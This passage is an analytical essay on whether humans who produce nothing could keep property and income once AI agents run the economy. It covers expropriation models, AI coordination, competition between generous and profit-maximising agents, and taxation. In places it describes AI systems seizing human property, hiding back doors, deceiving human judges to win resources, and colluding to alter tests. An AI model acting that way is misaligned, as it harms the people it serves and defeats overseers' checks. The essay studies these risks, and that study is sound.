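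In the third case, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can flee. It can still gain by restraint, because people whom it robs of everything will produce less afterwards. Let S be what it gets in the year it takes everything, s what it can take in each later year, and T what it could collect every year as a moderate tax. If δ is the value it places today on a dollar next year, it will prefer to tax when

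δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, s is 20 and T is 60, the AI will tax as long as it values a dollar next year at 50 cents or more today. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be that patient.

Finally, the AI can steal from humans only once. After that, humans can produce just enough for themselves until the AI pays them in advance, because it can't steal goods that don't exist yet, such as zinc that nobody has mined.

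The last three cases all depend on human output, which unproductive humans lack. Suppose a woman lives on the income from a solar farm that machines maintain. The AI could tax her $60 of every $100 the farm earns, or take the farm and collect the whole $100 every year. Since the panels work equally well without her, s equals S. The left side of the formula is then zero, so the AI won't prefer the tax, however patient it is. She can't move the farm to a rival's territory, and she can't put pressure on the AI by striking because she does no work.

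Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He writes that it would have little reason to steal but might do enormous damage through pollution, and that humans could perhaps pay it to stop. The pensioner might be able to contribute to such a payment, but the worker with no savings could not.

So neither Salib and Goldstein's game nor most of Thompson's cases give AIs a reason to spare people who produce nothing. Human governments might protect such people's property while governments can still punish AIs. After that, unproductive people's safety would depend mainly on the reason Grace and Assadi give, that AIs would fear the precedent.

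### What humans do to animals

Humans take animals' land whenever they want it, and human law rarely stops them. This may be because animals can't understand an offer or keep an agreement, as Grace argued about ants. Assadi adds that partners don't need to be equally sophisticated. For example, Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man who sells ice cream on a beach, even though he probably couldn't follow the company's legal structure.

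Filan replies that a pig doesn't need to understand companies to want to stay alive. People eat pigs anyway, and they don't hold back for fear that a stronger species will one day follow their example. Assadi answers that animals don't keep a rule against killing each other, so nobody is breaking an agreement with them. Assadi adds that until recently, hardly any human had thought about what might come after humanity, whereas AIs will always know that newer AIs are coming.

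The second answer is better than the first. Chickens are harmless, but that doesn't protect them, though Assadi concedes that they are harmless only because they are so weak. Humans start with an advantage that chickens never had, because they wrote the law and already own property under it. That advantage will last only if AIs find it hard to agree to remove humans' legal protections.

### AIs that coordinate better than humans

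AIs might agree on this much more easily than humans could, but Assadi doubts that they will ever act as a single group. He writes that even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal, either because each hides what it knows or because neither can commit to keeping its word. AIs might show each other their code, but nobody can yet read a neural network well enough to be sure what it will do. They might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party could hide a back door in it.

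Filan thinks humans probably haven't discovered every great improvement in coordination yet. For example, an AI might accurately simulate a possible partner to see whether it would cheat. Assadi answers that some AIs would probably lack any such new ability, and that they would have reason to fear a rule that only those with the ability can own property.

AIs don't have to coordinate perfectly to be dangerous, though. In the model of theft, if they can credibly promise that the looting will stop with humans, p falls almost to zero, even if they still disagree about everything else. Better coordination could also help them catch lone thieves, so it may protect humans from small robberies while raising the risk of a large one.

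There may also be far fewer independent AIs than running agents. Salib and Goldstein observe that millions of copies with identical goals are best thought of as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. If copies of three models did most of the world's work, Grace's crowd of a million robots might be closer to her example of three.

### The Cherokee

In the nineteenth century, the United States drove the Cherokee from their land despite its treaties with them. Assadi, who says he is no expert on the period, discusses the case at some length because it looks so bad for his argument. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American nations to take up modern farming, which needs much less land than hunting, and then give up most of their other land in partly forced sales. The Cherokee did adopt modern farming and a system of government similar to the American one, but settlers invaded their territory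 anyway. Andrew Jackson's government then abandoned Jefferson's policy, took the land and sent the Cherokee to Oklahoma.

Assadi blames the removal on racism and a shortage of police to keep the settlers out. He argues that it was a mistake even for the United States, because nations further west learned not to trust American promises and the wars against them became more costly. He suggests that an AI that calculated carefully would not make the same mistake.

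Even if he is right about the costs, the case is a problem for the theory that thieves fear being next. Millions of white Americans owned property, and the removal doesn't seem to have made them fear for it. They saw a clear line between themselves and the victims, and they expected the government to stop there. The Cherokee had taken up farming, signed treaties and adopted a constitution similar to that of the United States, which is roughly how Grace would blur such a line, but they were still removed.

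The Cherokee were a separate nation dealing with a stronger one, whereas humans and AIs could share courts and companies from the beginning. Assadi expects them to, because he thinks AIs will be better than humans at some tasks and worse at others for a long time. He therefore expects AIs to have to work within human institutions before they could do without them. He agrees that humans would be in more danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appeared suddenly.

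Filan draws a different lesson: property rights are hard to restore once somebody has violated them. He imagines that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of trying to expropriate humans. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one tries is about 63 percent. Assadi replies that the other AIs would have a reason to stop it, as the American government should have stopped the settlers.

AIs might also take most of what humans own without taking everything. Assadi thinks Jefferson's plan, which would have left the Cherokee with perhaps a tenth of their land, was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. He thinks humans might get a similar settlement if they denied AIs all rights and ended up fighting them. A pensioner who kept a tenth of a $60,000 income would have $6,000 a year.

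## Whether competition would remove agents that give

Laws against theft would not stop one agent from outgrowing another. Suppose two AI agents run freight companies in the same city, and both obey the law. One reinvests all its profit, while the other spends part of its profit on food for people who can't pay. Some writers expect the first agent to end up with nearly everything, because it always has more to invest. Others think the generous agent can keep up, since it can run its trucks the same way.

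### Copying a ruthless rival

The more hopeful view depends on the strategy-stealing assumption (Christiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with harmful aims could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that the humans can later use it for whatever they want.

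The name comes from mathematics. In noughts and crosses an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a sure way to win. If she had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method against her. Similarly, an agent that wants to end hunger could buy the same trucks and bid for the same contracts as one that wants paperclips, until the time came to spend the money.

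An agent that copies a ruthless rival in every respect gives nothing away until the race is over. It could sensibly invest for a century before paying for something that can wait, such as sequencing genomes, but a worker with no savings needs to eat this week. The generous freight agent therefore has to give from the start, unlike its rival, and the important question is how far this sets it back.

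One of the essay's readers, Wei Dai, doubted that humans could copy a subtle strategy they didn't understand. An AI that deferred to its owner's mistakes would lose to an AI that had no owner. Christiano replied that the owner could give a more general instruction, such as to make money and keep her in control of the company and its profits, and leave the method to the AI. That seems reasonable as long as the owner does stay in control. Dai also suggested that the assumption is better understood as a goal than as something to take for granted. Christiano had written it as a premise for other arguments, and said he would welcome a separate name for the goal of making it true.

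### Rivals that want only to grow

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that whether humans can compete and whether human values can compete are different questions. He gives the example of a security guard who watches over someone's children. The guard does the work, but the parents' love for the children directs it. Carlsmith expects human labour to be hopelessly uncompetitive at nearly every job in the long run, but a machine could guard the children on the parents' behalf. Similarly, machines could do all the work at the generous freight company, and the people it feeds wouldn't need to be competitive at any job.

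Carlsmith thinks competition could go wrong in two ways even if AIs worked faithfully for good values. One is a negative-sum race, which leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. Suppose two agents with $100 million each spend $30 million on armed robots because the other does. Neither is safer, and both would rather have kept the money. So they have a reason to make an agreement, and Carlsmith is optimistic that agents will settle many such races this way.

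The other danger is a power-maximiser, an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake. Carlsmith imagines one racing other agents across the universe. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. An agent that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would want to avoid the waste, so it and a generous agent would readily agree not to burn galaxies this way. But this power-maximiser wants to burn resources quickly, so the others have nothing better to offer it.

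The freight agent whose only final value is profit is a milder kind of power-maximiser, because it wants to have wealth rather than burn it. It would reject a deal for both companies to give 1 percent of their wealth to the hungry, since that would leave it poorer, but it would sign a treaty that saved it $30 million on armed robots. Carlsmith's claim that nobody can bargain with power-maximisers is right about deals that would slow their growth, but probably too strong for other deals.

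He lists several other ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail:

- A good agent may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, while its rival does all three.
- The most competitive methods may cause suffering or require tyranny, which a good agent would count as a loss in itself.
- A good agent may spend money on preventing value drift in its successors, while its rival doesn't care what its successors want.
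- It may be easier to persuade people of some values than of others.
- An agent that doesn't stop to think may move faster, even if it makes mistakes by its own standards.
- A good agent may need to protect fragile biological humans.

The last of these matters most for unproductive humans. Unlike trucks, people need clean air, mild temperatures and regular meals. If a rival wanted the generous agent's land, it could threaten to poison the valley where the people that agent supports live, and the generous agent could make no similar threat in return.

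A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that many of these handicaps could affect bad agents too. An agent devoted to rare orchids, for instance, would also have something fragile to protect. Carlsmith agreed that he could choose the most troublesome rival, and that good values would probably be at a disadvantage against at least one possible rival. Much therefore depends on whether anyone creates power-maximisers. He thinks they could also emerge gradually, because an agent that comes to value money for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that wants it only as a means.

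His remedy is to stop people from creating power-maximisers, or at least keep power-maximisers from growing large. He finds this frightening because an authority strong enough to do it could also become a tyranny or end useful experiments. He still thinks the best futures would need much of this control.

### What giving costs a growing agent

How badly a gift damages the giver depends on how the size of the gift changes as the giver grows. Let W be the giver's wealth, g the rate at which wealth grows when its owner reinvests everything, and c the cost of its gifts each year. If c never changes, wealth changes each year by

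W′ = gW − c

which has the solution

W(t) = (W₀ − c/g)·e^(gt) + c/g

where W₀ is starting wealth. A rival that starts with the same wealth and gives nothing will have W₀·e^(gt). As time passes, the giver's wealth settles at a constant fraction of the rival's:

1 − c/(gW₀)

If the gifts cost 0.1 percent of starting wealth a year and wealth grows at 10 percent a year, the giver ends up with 99 percent of the rival's wealth. This is because the giver could have put 1 percent of its wealth into a fund on the first day, paid for the gifts forever from the fund's 10 percent return, and invested the other 99 percent exactly as its rival did.

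The giver's income in the first year is gW₀, so its permanent loss equals the share of that income it gives away. Once world output had grown a hundredfold, an agent with a tenth of world income could give every human $10,000 a year for about 6.6 percent of its income, and would end up about 6.6 percent poorer than a rival that gave nothing. But an agent that starts giving too early can ruin itself. If its gifts cost 12 percent of its starting wealth each year and its wealth grows at 10 percent, it will be bankrupt in 18 years.

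If the agent instead gives 1 percent of its wealth every year, its wealth grows at 9 percent a year while the rival's grows at 10. After t years it has e^(−0.01t) of the rival's wealth, which is 37 percent after 100 years and 0.7 percent after 500. If everyone else gave in this way, a power-maximiser that began with 1 percent of the world's wealth would own half of it after about 460 years.

An agent can fall behind in this way without making donations. The freight agent that turned down profitable contracts because they would push up food prices also accepted a lower return on its wealth, so it would fall further behind every year. It could avoid this by taking the contracts and spending a fixed sum on feeding the people the contracts harmed, if money could remedy the harm.

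| What the agent gives, if wealth grows at 10 percent | Share of a non-giver's wealth after 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum, 0.1 percent of starting wealth a year | 99% | 99% |
| 1 percent of its income each year | 90% | 61% |
| A sum that starts at 0.1 percent of wealth and rises as fast as the rival's wealth | 90% | 50% |
| 1 percent of its wealth each year | 37% | 0.7% |

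In the third row, the people the agent supports need land, and rents rise as fast as the economy grows. The gifts are tiny at first, but the giver's wealth as a share of its rival's falls by 0.1 percentage points every year, and it runs out of money after 1,000 years. If the cost of support rises at 9 percent a year instead of 10, the giver stays in business permanently with 90 percent of the rival's wealth. So it matters whether the cost of keeping people alive rises even slightly more slowly than the giver's wealth.

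After 100 years of giving away 1 percent of its wealth annually, the agent is still about 8,000 times as rich as when it started. Its shrinking share of wealth endangers it mainly when it has to outbid its rival for land or defend itself against attack. In the discussion of Carlsmith's argument, one reader thought it about 80 percent likely that whoever first reaches resources in space could defend them fairly easily. If the same were true on Earth, an agent with 37 percent of its rival's wealth would probably be safe, but one with 0.7 percent would be safe only if defence took less than a hundredth of the resources that attack does.

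### When there is no profit to give

In a sufficiently competitive market, a generous agent may fail at once rather than slowly falling behind. Suppose a freight agent leases its trucks and computers, pays $10,000 to make a delivery and can charge only $10,000 for it, because any number of other agents will do the job at that price. If it also spends $100 per delivery on feeding people, it will lose its customers if it raises its price and go bankrupt if it doesn't. Copied minds are in the same position once their wages have fallen to the cost of running them.

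An agent that owns its trucks can give money away even in a perfectly competitive market. When economists say that competition drives profit to zero, they usually mean profit beyond the normal return on the owner's capital. If the trucks are worth $1 million and capital normally returns 10 percent, the agent still earns $100,000 a year, and it can give some of this away without charging customers more. Competition would therefore remove generous agents much faster if they own nothing than if they own land, machines or chips.

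### When growth slows or stops

The 99 percent figure depends on rapid growth. If wealth grew at 2 percent a year instead of 10, an agent whose gifts each year cost 0.1 percent of its starting wealth would end up with 95 percent of its rival's wealth. At 0.2 percent growth it would end up with half, and at 0.1 percent or less its wealth would fall towards zero as a fraction of its rival's.

But when growth stops makes a large difference. Suppose the agent's wealth grows at 10 percent for 50 years before growth stops. The agent is then about 147 times as rich as at the start, while its gifts still cost the same. Even if its remaining wealth earned nothing, like a store of fuel, it could keep giving for roughly 147,000 years.

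Growth could also stop because there is nothing left to invest in, even though farms and solar panels still produce income every year. A giver could pay for its gifts out of that income without selling any property. A rival that saved instead would gain no lasting advantage unless it could use the savings to buy other owners' property or pay for an attack. The end of growth would therefore help givers that own lasting sources of income and can defend them, but hurt those that live by using up a stock of resources.

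### Whether markets select for profit

Economists have long debated whether competition leaves only firms that maximise profit. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms with positive profits survive and firms with losses disappear. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that survivors behave as if they were maximising their expected returns. Alchian thought a firm only had to do better than its rivals, as Dutta and Radner (1999) note in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. If every freight company in a city spent the same amount on feeding the hungry, none would fall behind until a company that gave nothing entered the market.

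Blume and Easley (2002) test the argument in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* with a model in which each owner has one firm and nobody can borrow. Every year the owner spends part of the revenue on herself and uses the rest to buy next year's inputs. If two owners are equally patient but one maximises profit and consistently earns a higher return, the other's share of all capital shrinks towards zero.

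A firm that maximises profit can lose if owners differ in patience. Survival depends on the return multiplied by the discount factor, which measures how much the owner values spending next year relative to spending now. Suppose one owner maximises profit, turns each dollar into $1.10 and has a discount factor of 0.94, for a product of 1.034. Another owner turns each dollar into only $1.08 but has a discount factor of 0.97, for a product of about 1.048. The second owner eventually has nearly all the wealth, because her higher saving outweighs her lower return.

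Blume and Easley don't discuss charity, but their result suggests that the effect of giving depends on where the money comes from. In their model, what an owner likes to buy for herself doesn't affect whether she survives. So if she feeds a town instead of buying a yacht, and invests as much as before, giving doesn't hurt her chances. But if her rival is an AI that spends nothing on consumption, every dollar she spends on herself or on others puts her at a disadvantage.

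Adding investors weakens the case for selection. If all investors correctly predict returns, they never fund a less profitable firm, so competition has no such firms to remove. If their predictions differ, Blume and Easley show that investors who are wrong can keep such firms in business indefinitely, and may even get richer. A generous company might last in the same way if it had generous investors, though we shouldn't count on their wealth growing.

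Dutta and Radner conclude that a firm that maximises profit is certain to fail eventually. By profit they mean the total the firm can be expected to pay its investors, with later payments counting for less. Beyond a certain size, the firm earns too little on an extra dollar to justify keeping it, so the manager pays out the excess. The firm's reserves therefore never exceed a fixed limit, and a run of bad years eventually uses them up. A firm that regularly pays out less than it earns on average can build up larger reserves and has some chance of lasting for ever. If new firms are varied enough, practically all the firms that remain after a long time will not have maximised profit.

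A made-up example shows what this means for gifts. Suppose a freight company has $100 million in reserve and earns $10 million in an average year, with a standard deviation of $25 million. If its earnings vary randomly in the way Dutta and Radner assume, and the size of the business stays the same, the chance that it ever runs out of money is

e^(−2my/σ²)

where y is the reserve, m is what it keeps in an average year and σ is the standard deviation. If the company pays $5 million a year to its investors, the chance of failure is about 20 percent. Giving another $1 million to the hungry raises it to 28 percent. If the company pays nobody anything, the chance falls to 4 percent.

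Dutta and Radner's result implies that firms risk failure by paying out too much, but it doesn't show that giving helps an agent survive. The freight agent that pursues only profit would keep most of its earnings, so it would be much less likely to fail than the firm in their model.

Among a few large firms, even that agent might not be the best survivor. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, argues that firms with enough market power to affect one another can survive by being spiteful. Suppose a firm cuts its prices so far that its own profit falls from $10 million to $8 million, while its rival's falls from $10 million to $5 million. It earns less than before, but it now earns $3 million more than its rival. So the theory that allows firms with motives other than profit to survive allows this for nasty firms as well as kind ones.

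Companies that donate to charity are weak evidence that agents can give money away and still survive. A company that gives 1 percent of its profit each year falls behind very slowly, like the agent in the table that gives 1 percent of its income. Some donations also pay for themselves by pleasing customers or attracting staff, so an agent interested only in profit would make them too. An anonymous gift to people who will never buy from the company would be much better evidence of generosity.

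### Breeding and natural selection

Competition could also change agents' goals. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour selfish AIs. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) explains the argument and a reply he wrote with fellow philosopher Simon Friederich.

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, offspring must inherit their parents' traits, and those traits must affect survival and reproduction. AI systems seem to meet all three. Different companies' models vary, each new version resembles the last, and the weaker ones lose out in the market. Companies and governments will adopt whichever agents best help them beat their rivals. Hendrycks expects these agents to be "deceptive" and "power-seeking" and to "follow weak moral constraints".

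Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems meet the conditions, but deny that selection has to produce selfishness. Dogs also meet them, and most breeds are friendly because breeders didn't let aggressive dogs have puppies. Humans still decide which AI models to develop and release, so Boudry regards AIs as domesticated. Fierce competition between companies needn't make their products dangerous either. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Even a hostile government, he argues, would want weapons that obey it rather than pursue their own ambitions.

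This is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce AIs that turn on their makers, but it is less reassuring for unproductive humans. Airline passengers can make flying safer because they buy tickets, but a man with no money can't influence which freight agent succeeds. Customers and owners will select for agents that are cheap, honest and obedient to them, and most will have no particular reason to pay for one that also feeds strangers. This selection can produce a perfectly obedient agent that lets people starve because its owner told it to save money.

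Boudry and Hendrycks disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Boudry accepts that very intelligent AIs could become dangerous if people let them compete in conditions where the most ruthless survived and reproduced. In early 2025 he saw no sign that this was about to happen. He counts AI systems as domesticated if humans control their reproduction, and that control weakens as AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors.

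### AIs that design their successors

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, has worked out some of the mathematics of this kind of evolution in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). In biology, mutations are small and random, and another mutation can roughly undo them, but an AI could completely redesign its successor in one generation. Harris therefore models evolution as a tree that keeps branching and never returns to an earlier program. Each program has certain probabilities of designing various successors. Humans decide how much computing power those successors get, and Harris calls this amount the program's fitness.

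Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. A program could design a worse successor, which designs an even worse one, until fitness falls to zero. A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. Harris measures this by the lineage exponent, roughly the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply in each generation. If a line's exponent is lower than that of the population as a whole, its share of the population shrinks to nothing, even if the line was very successful at first.

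Harris doesn't model giving, but his measure helps explain the growth cases. Treat each year as a generation and each agent's wealth as the size of its line. If an agent gives nothing, its wealth multiplies by 1.10 a year. If it always gives up one percentage point of growth, its wealth multiplies by 1.09, so its share falls to zero. If it gives a fixed sum each year, its wealth multiplies by slightly less than 1.10 at first, but the multiplier approaches 1.10 as the agent gets richer, so its exponent is the same as the non-giver's. Equal exponents don't guarantee survival. In one of Harris's examples, a line's disadvantage shrinks every generation, but so slowly that its share still falls to zero. The agent that gives a fixed sum survives because its disadvantage shrinks exponentially.

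Harris also proves that fitness will rise to the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only exact copies of itself. Locked copies ensure that evolution never loses a good design. But if humans allocate computing power according to profit alone, and generous programs always earn a little less than the best ungenerous ones, the same process will steadily replace generous programs with ungenerous ones.

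People could instead give more computing power to agents that feed the hungry, but they might reward agents for looking generous. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of contributions from real ability and from deceiving human judges. If programs inherit the two traits independently, and the same conditions hold, evolution maximises both. An agent that fed many people and exaggerated the number would then do better than an honest agent that fed just as many.

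Harris suggests that objective tests would reduce this pressure towards deceiving people, though programs might still cheat the tests. A test of generosity could count payments that reached real people's bank accounts, rather than rely on judges' impressions of an agent's kindness. Harris's model leaves out communication between AIs, alliances, and any change in strategy when humans or other AIs change theirs. The results are therefore least reliable for the agents that would matter most here, which could understand the test and work together to change it.

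## Whether legal rights would buy a living

People with enforceable rights might not need generous agents. Even if competition removed every generous agent, the rest might still obey the law, perhaps because each could be robbed next if the law broke down. A pensioner would then still have her shares, and a citizen who owned nothing would still have his vote and any benefits the law granted him. But they could eat only if those shares and benefits bought enough food.

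### How much a person would need to own

Let p be what a person needs to live on this year, π the rate at which that cost rises each year, and r the return on her savings. To live on the savings for ever, she needs

p/(r − π)

If p is $20,000, r is 8 percent and π is 3 percent, she needs $400,000. The savings earn $32,000 in the first year. She spends $20,000 and reinvests $12,000, so the savings grow 3 percent, as fast as prices. If π is 7 percent, she needs $2 million, because she has to reinvest $140,000 of the $160,000 she earns. Once π reaches 8 percent, no sum is enough, because keeping up with prices would take her whole return.

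A person who only has to support herself for another 50 years can manage with less.

| Yearly rise in her living costs | Savings needed to live for ever | Savings needed for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $400,000 | $363,000 |
| 7% | $2,000,000 | $744,000 |
| 8% | No sum is enough | $926,000 |
| 10% | No sum is enough | $1,503,000 |

Even if living costs rise faster than savings, a rich enough person can support herself until she dies. But her children would inherit nothing, and they would probably be unproductive too.

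### Land and energy

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how living costs could rise in a booming economy. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Markets might also stop producing goods that need a lot of these resources, because people would have a shrinking share of the money. Entertainment, meanwhile, could be almost free. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on how AI would change the incentives of states and companies, similarly predicts that cafés and marketing firms will lose their customers while landlords and energy companies earn more than ever.

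Most of what people buy could still get cheaper. Suppose $4,000 of the $20,000 she spends each year pays for land and energy, whose prices rise by 7 percent a year, and the other $16,000 pays for things whose prices fall by 2 percent a year. At first, her total costs hardly change. But if her savings return 8 percent a year, she needs $400,000 to pay for land and energy for ever and only $160,000 for everything else. Land and energy therefore take up more than two thirds of the savings she needs, though they start as a fifth of her spending.

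She could protect herself by owning the things whose prices are rising. If she already has a house, a large vegetable plot and enough solar panels, she needs only the $160,000. Shares in a robot maker might make her richer, but the vegetable plot will feed her however high rents rise.

Land rents also can't grow faster than investors' returns permanently. The formula for the savings she needs also gives the price of a field, if p is now the rent, π is the rate at which rents rise and r is the return that investors require. If r is 8 percent, a field that earns $1,000 a year is worth $20,000 when rents rise by 3 percent a year and $100,000 when they rise by 7 percent. If investors expected rents to rise by 8 percent a year for ever, the field would be worth more than any finite price, and nobody could afford to buy it.

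But the r in that argument is the return earned by the investors who set the price of land, and her return might be lower. If AI firms earn 20 percent on new factories while her fund earns 8 percent, rents could rise by 10 percent a year for decades. The firms could easily pay those rents, but she would eventually run out of money.

So far, rents have not grown much faster than the rest of the economy. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of all income, a share that has stayed fairly flat. That is reassuring about ordinary growth, but the data come from a period when people still did nearly all the work, so a competing use for farmland on this scale would be new.

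Law could also keep living costs down. Growiec and colleagues describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by Larsen and others in which countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap how many robots and how much computing power it can produce. Fewer buyers would then compete for farmland outside the zones. But the cap would also slow growth, leaving less income to support people.

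### Whether owners would stay in control

Some people doubt that humans would stay in charge of an AI economy just because they owned everything when it began. They point to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the wealth and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Factories and railways needed huge investments, which these families were well placed to make. Yet within 100 to 200 years the aristocracy had lost most of its power, in many countries without a revolution.

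One explanation is that most of the growth came from new kinds of business. A landowner who wanted a share of it had to sell or mortgage his fields and then guess which railway would succeed. Ordinary savers may have the same difficulty with AI, since index funds can't hold every new firm, and some new firms grow without much outside money.

Shareholders also know less about a company than its managers do. If the managers are AIs that think faster than any shareholder, shareholders may have the legal right to dismiss them but not know when to use it.

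Finally, owners can't capture all the gains from growth. They would have to know exactly how much each business was worth to the agent running it and charge that much for their capital. Nobody knows this about a new industry, so AI agents would keep some of the profit and reinvest it.

Humans would eventually lose control of the economy even if AIs kept only a small share of the gains on human property. Suppose that humans own everything at first, and that AIs keep a tenth of those gains each time the economy doubles. After 20 doublings, humans own about 36 percent of the economy. If AIs keep half of the gains, humans own only 0.3 percent.

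The best reply is that the economy is by then about a million times larger. With the smaller leak, humans are about 376,000 times as rich as when they started, and with the larger one they are more than 3,000 times as rich. The leak is a strong argument about who will run the economy, but it gives an owner little reason to fear hunger unless land and energy prices rise nearly as fast as the economy grows. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome relative disempowerment and count it as an enormous loss even if nobody's living standard falls, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards what they want.

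People also disagree about what the history of aristocrats shows. The heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, which suggests that owning capital protected families even as it stopped giving them power, but that average counts only the families that stayed noble. Nobles may have made up about 2 percent of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, and far fewer people live on inherited land today. The people who debated this online had no figures on what happened to the families that did not stay noble.

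The comparison would also be much weaker if AI managers were loyal. The industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were getting rich for themselves, whereas a loyal AI would invest in the new industries on its owner's behalf.

### Losing property lawfully

An agent that never steals could still end up with the pensioner's shares. It could persuade her to make a bad investment, get her to sign a contract she doesn't understand, or lobby for a law that lets it buy her land cheaply against her will. Companies already use advertising, small print and lobbyists, and a superintelligent agent would presumably be much better at using them.

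The enclosure of common land in England shows that people can lose access to resources by legal means. Between roughly 1760 and 1830, Parliament passed many acts that turned land where villagers had grazed animals or gathered fuel into private property. Many villagers became landless labourers as a result.

Defenders of enclosure reply that it probably helped farms grow more food, and that living standards in England rose for every social class over the next century. They argue that reforms like this usually create more winners than losers. But the villagers' descendants gained largely because factories needed workers and paid them. Unproductive humans who lost their land to an AI firm could not recover that way, and the winners might mostly be AIs.

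An agent that tried to persuade the pensioner would only have to succeed once. If she had a 2 percent chance each year of signing away everything, she would have about a 64 percent chance of losing it all within 50 years. An AI adviser of her own could lower that risk, provided it was as capable as the sellers' agents and really worked for her.

A better defence is to make some property impossible to sell. Growiec and colleagues discuss "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. They argue that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate these holdings, because inequality would return if people could sell them. The same rule would protect her from bad contracts, since she could not sell her holding even if a buyer persuaded her to.

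Agents could still lobby legislators to lift the ban on selling, and people who wanted the cash might support them. So owners would depend on politics too, though much less than people who own nothing.

### What a willing state could do

The survey by Growiec and colleagues compares ways to share income with people who own no property, in scenarios ranging from AI as a mere tool to AIs that own capital alongside humans. It leaves out the scenario where AIs ignore human property rights, because tax law wouldn't matter then. Once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income eventually goes to physical capital, including computer chips and robots.

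Their least effective policy is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. It might raise a lot of money at first. But AI software can run on whatever hardware exists, so hardware becomes the scarce resource and its owners collect most of the income. If the tax takes half of what AI software earns, it raises 10 percent of all income when software's share is 20 percent, but only 0.5 percent once that share has fallen to 1 percent. This prediction could be wrong if one company kept a monopoly on the best model and could charge a high price indefinitely.

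Growiec and colleagues think universal basic capital would work best, along with a basic income paid for by a tax on capital. The two could give people the same amount of money, but they differ in who owns the capital. Under the tax, a few people still own the chips and robots and have an incentive to hide them, move them abroad or lobby for smaller payments. Basic capital also grows automatically with the economy, whereas legislators have to decide how quickly a basic income should rise.

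How a basic income is raised each year could determine whether people can afford to eat. If it starts at $20,000, just enough to live on, and rises by 3 percent a year while living costs rise by 7 percent, after 20 years it will cover less than half of those costs. Linking the payment to average consumer prices might not solve the problem, because poor people spend a larger share of their money on food, rent and heating, and those prices could rise faster than the average.

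Other taxes have different weaknesses:

- **Consumption:** A tax on consumption does little to discourage investment, so it could be useful during the transition to full automation. It would raise too little if AIs used most of the economy's output for something other than human consumption.
- **Land:** Owners can't move land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a woman who lives off her own vegetable plot might have no cash to pay a tax that rises with the value of the land, so she would need an exemption.
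- **Energy:** Governments can measure electricity use with existing meters, and a carbon tax would also reduce pollution. If companies passed the tax on, however, people would pay more for heating.
- **Permits:** Under Plan A, governments would auction permits to build robots and computing hardware and pay the revenue to citizens. Evading the charge would be harder because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

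The survey measures inequality rather than hunger. By its main measure, paying everyone the same basic income has no effect on inequality by itself, because the gap between any two people stays the same size. But $20,000 would keep a citizen who owns nothing from starving. If the aim is to keep people alive, a basic income is more useful than the survey's measure suggests.

A basic income could also turn people into owners of capital. Suppose a man gets $25,000 a year, lives on $20,000 and invests the rest. If his payments and costs both rise by 3 percent a year and his investments earn 8 percent, he will have enough to live on without the state in about 34 years. The state would not have to support him forever, though 34 years is a long time to depend on it.

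### Whether the state would keep paying

Supporting everyone would take only 6.6 percent of world output if output grew tenfold, so a rich state could probably afford these payments. It is less clear whether the state would keep making them for people it no longer needed. Paul Christiano argued about this with the author in the comments under the post *The benevolence of the butcher*.

Christiano thought the simplest solution was for states to own capital or tax it, and spend the money on citizens. He didn't think this relied on benevolence, because states collect taxes by threatening force, and voters keep formal power over the state. Armed companies could in theory refuse to pay and overthrow the government, but so could today's defence contractors, which are nowhere near being able to do it.

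The author replied that today's institutions rest on mutual need. Even a tyrant can't kill most of his people, because the state would collapse. If AI removes that need, the institutions might survive for a while "out of inertia", but the powerful would gradually discover how much they could get away with.

Christiano answered that power often rests on shared expectations rather than usefulness. Kings ruled for centuries even though people could have stopped obeying them. Capitalists depend on expectations too, since almost everything they own is a legal title that police and courts have to enforce. If machines reliably follow the orders of whoever is formally in charge, they could strengthen a government that controls the army and the tax office at least as much as they strengthen the owners of AI companies.

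The author pointed out that kings did fall, among them Charles I and Louis XVI, and that feudalism collapsed when industry and firearms made it obsolete. The author suggested that AI might make democracy obsolete too. Christiano doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive 60 percent of income, and he thought democracies were more stable than monarchies because they have an accepted way to replace their leaders.

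Christiano is more convincing about taxes, since a government that controls its army can tax anyone. But the author makes the stronger case about who would control the army, because a robot army would have no informers to expose a conspirator. Christiano accepted that revolutions and coups now act as a check on governments, and that a world without them would need stronger formal checks to ensure the army really worked for the voters.

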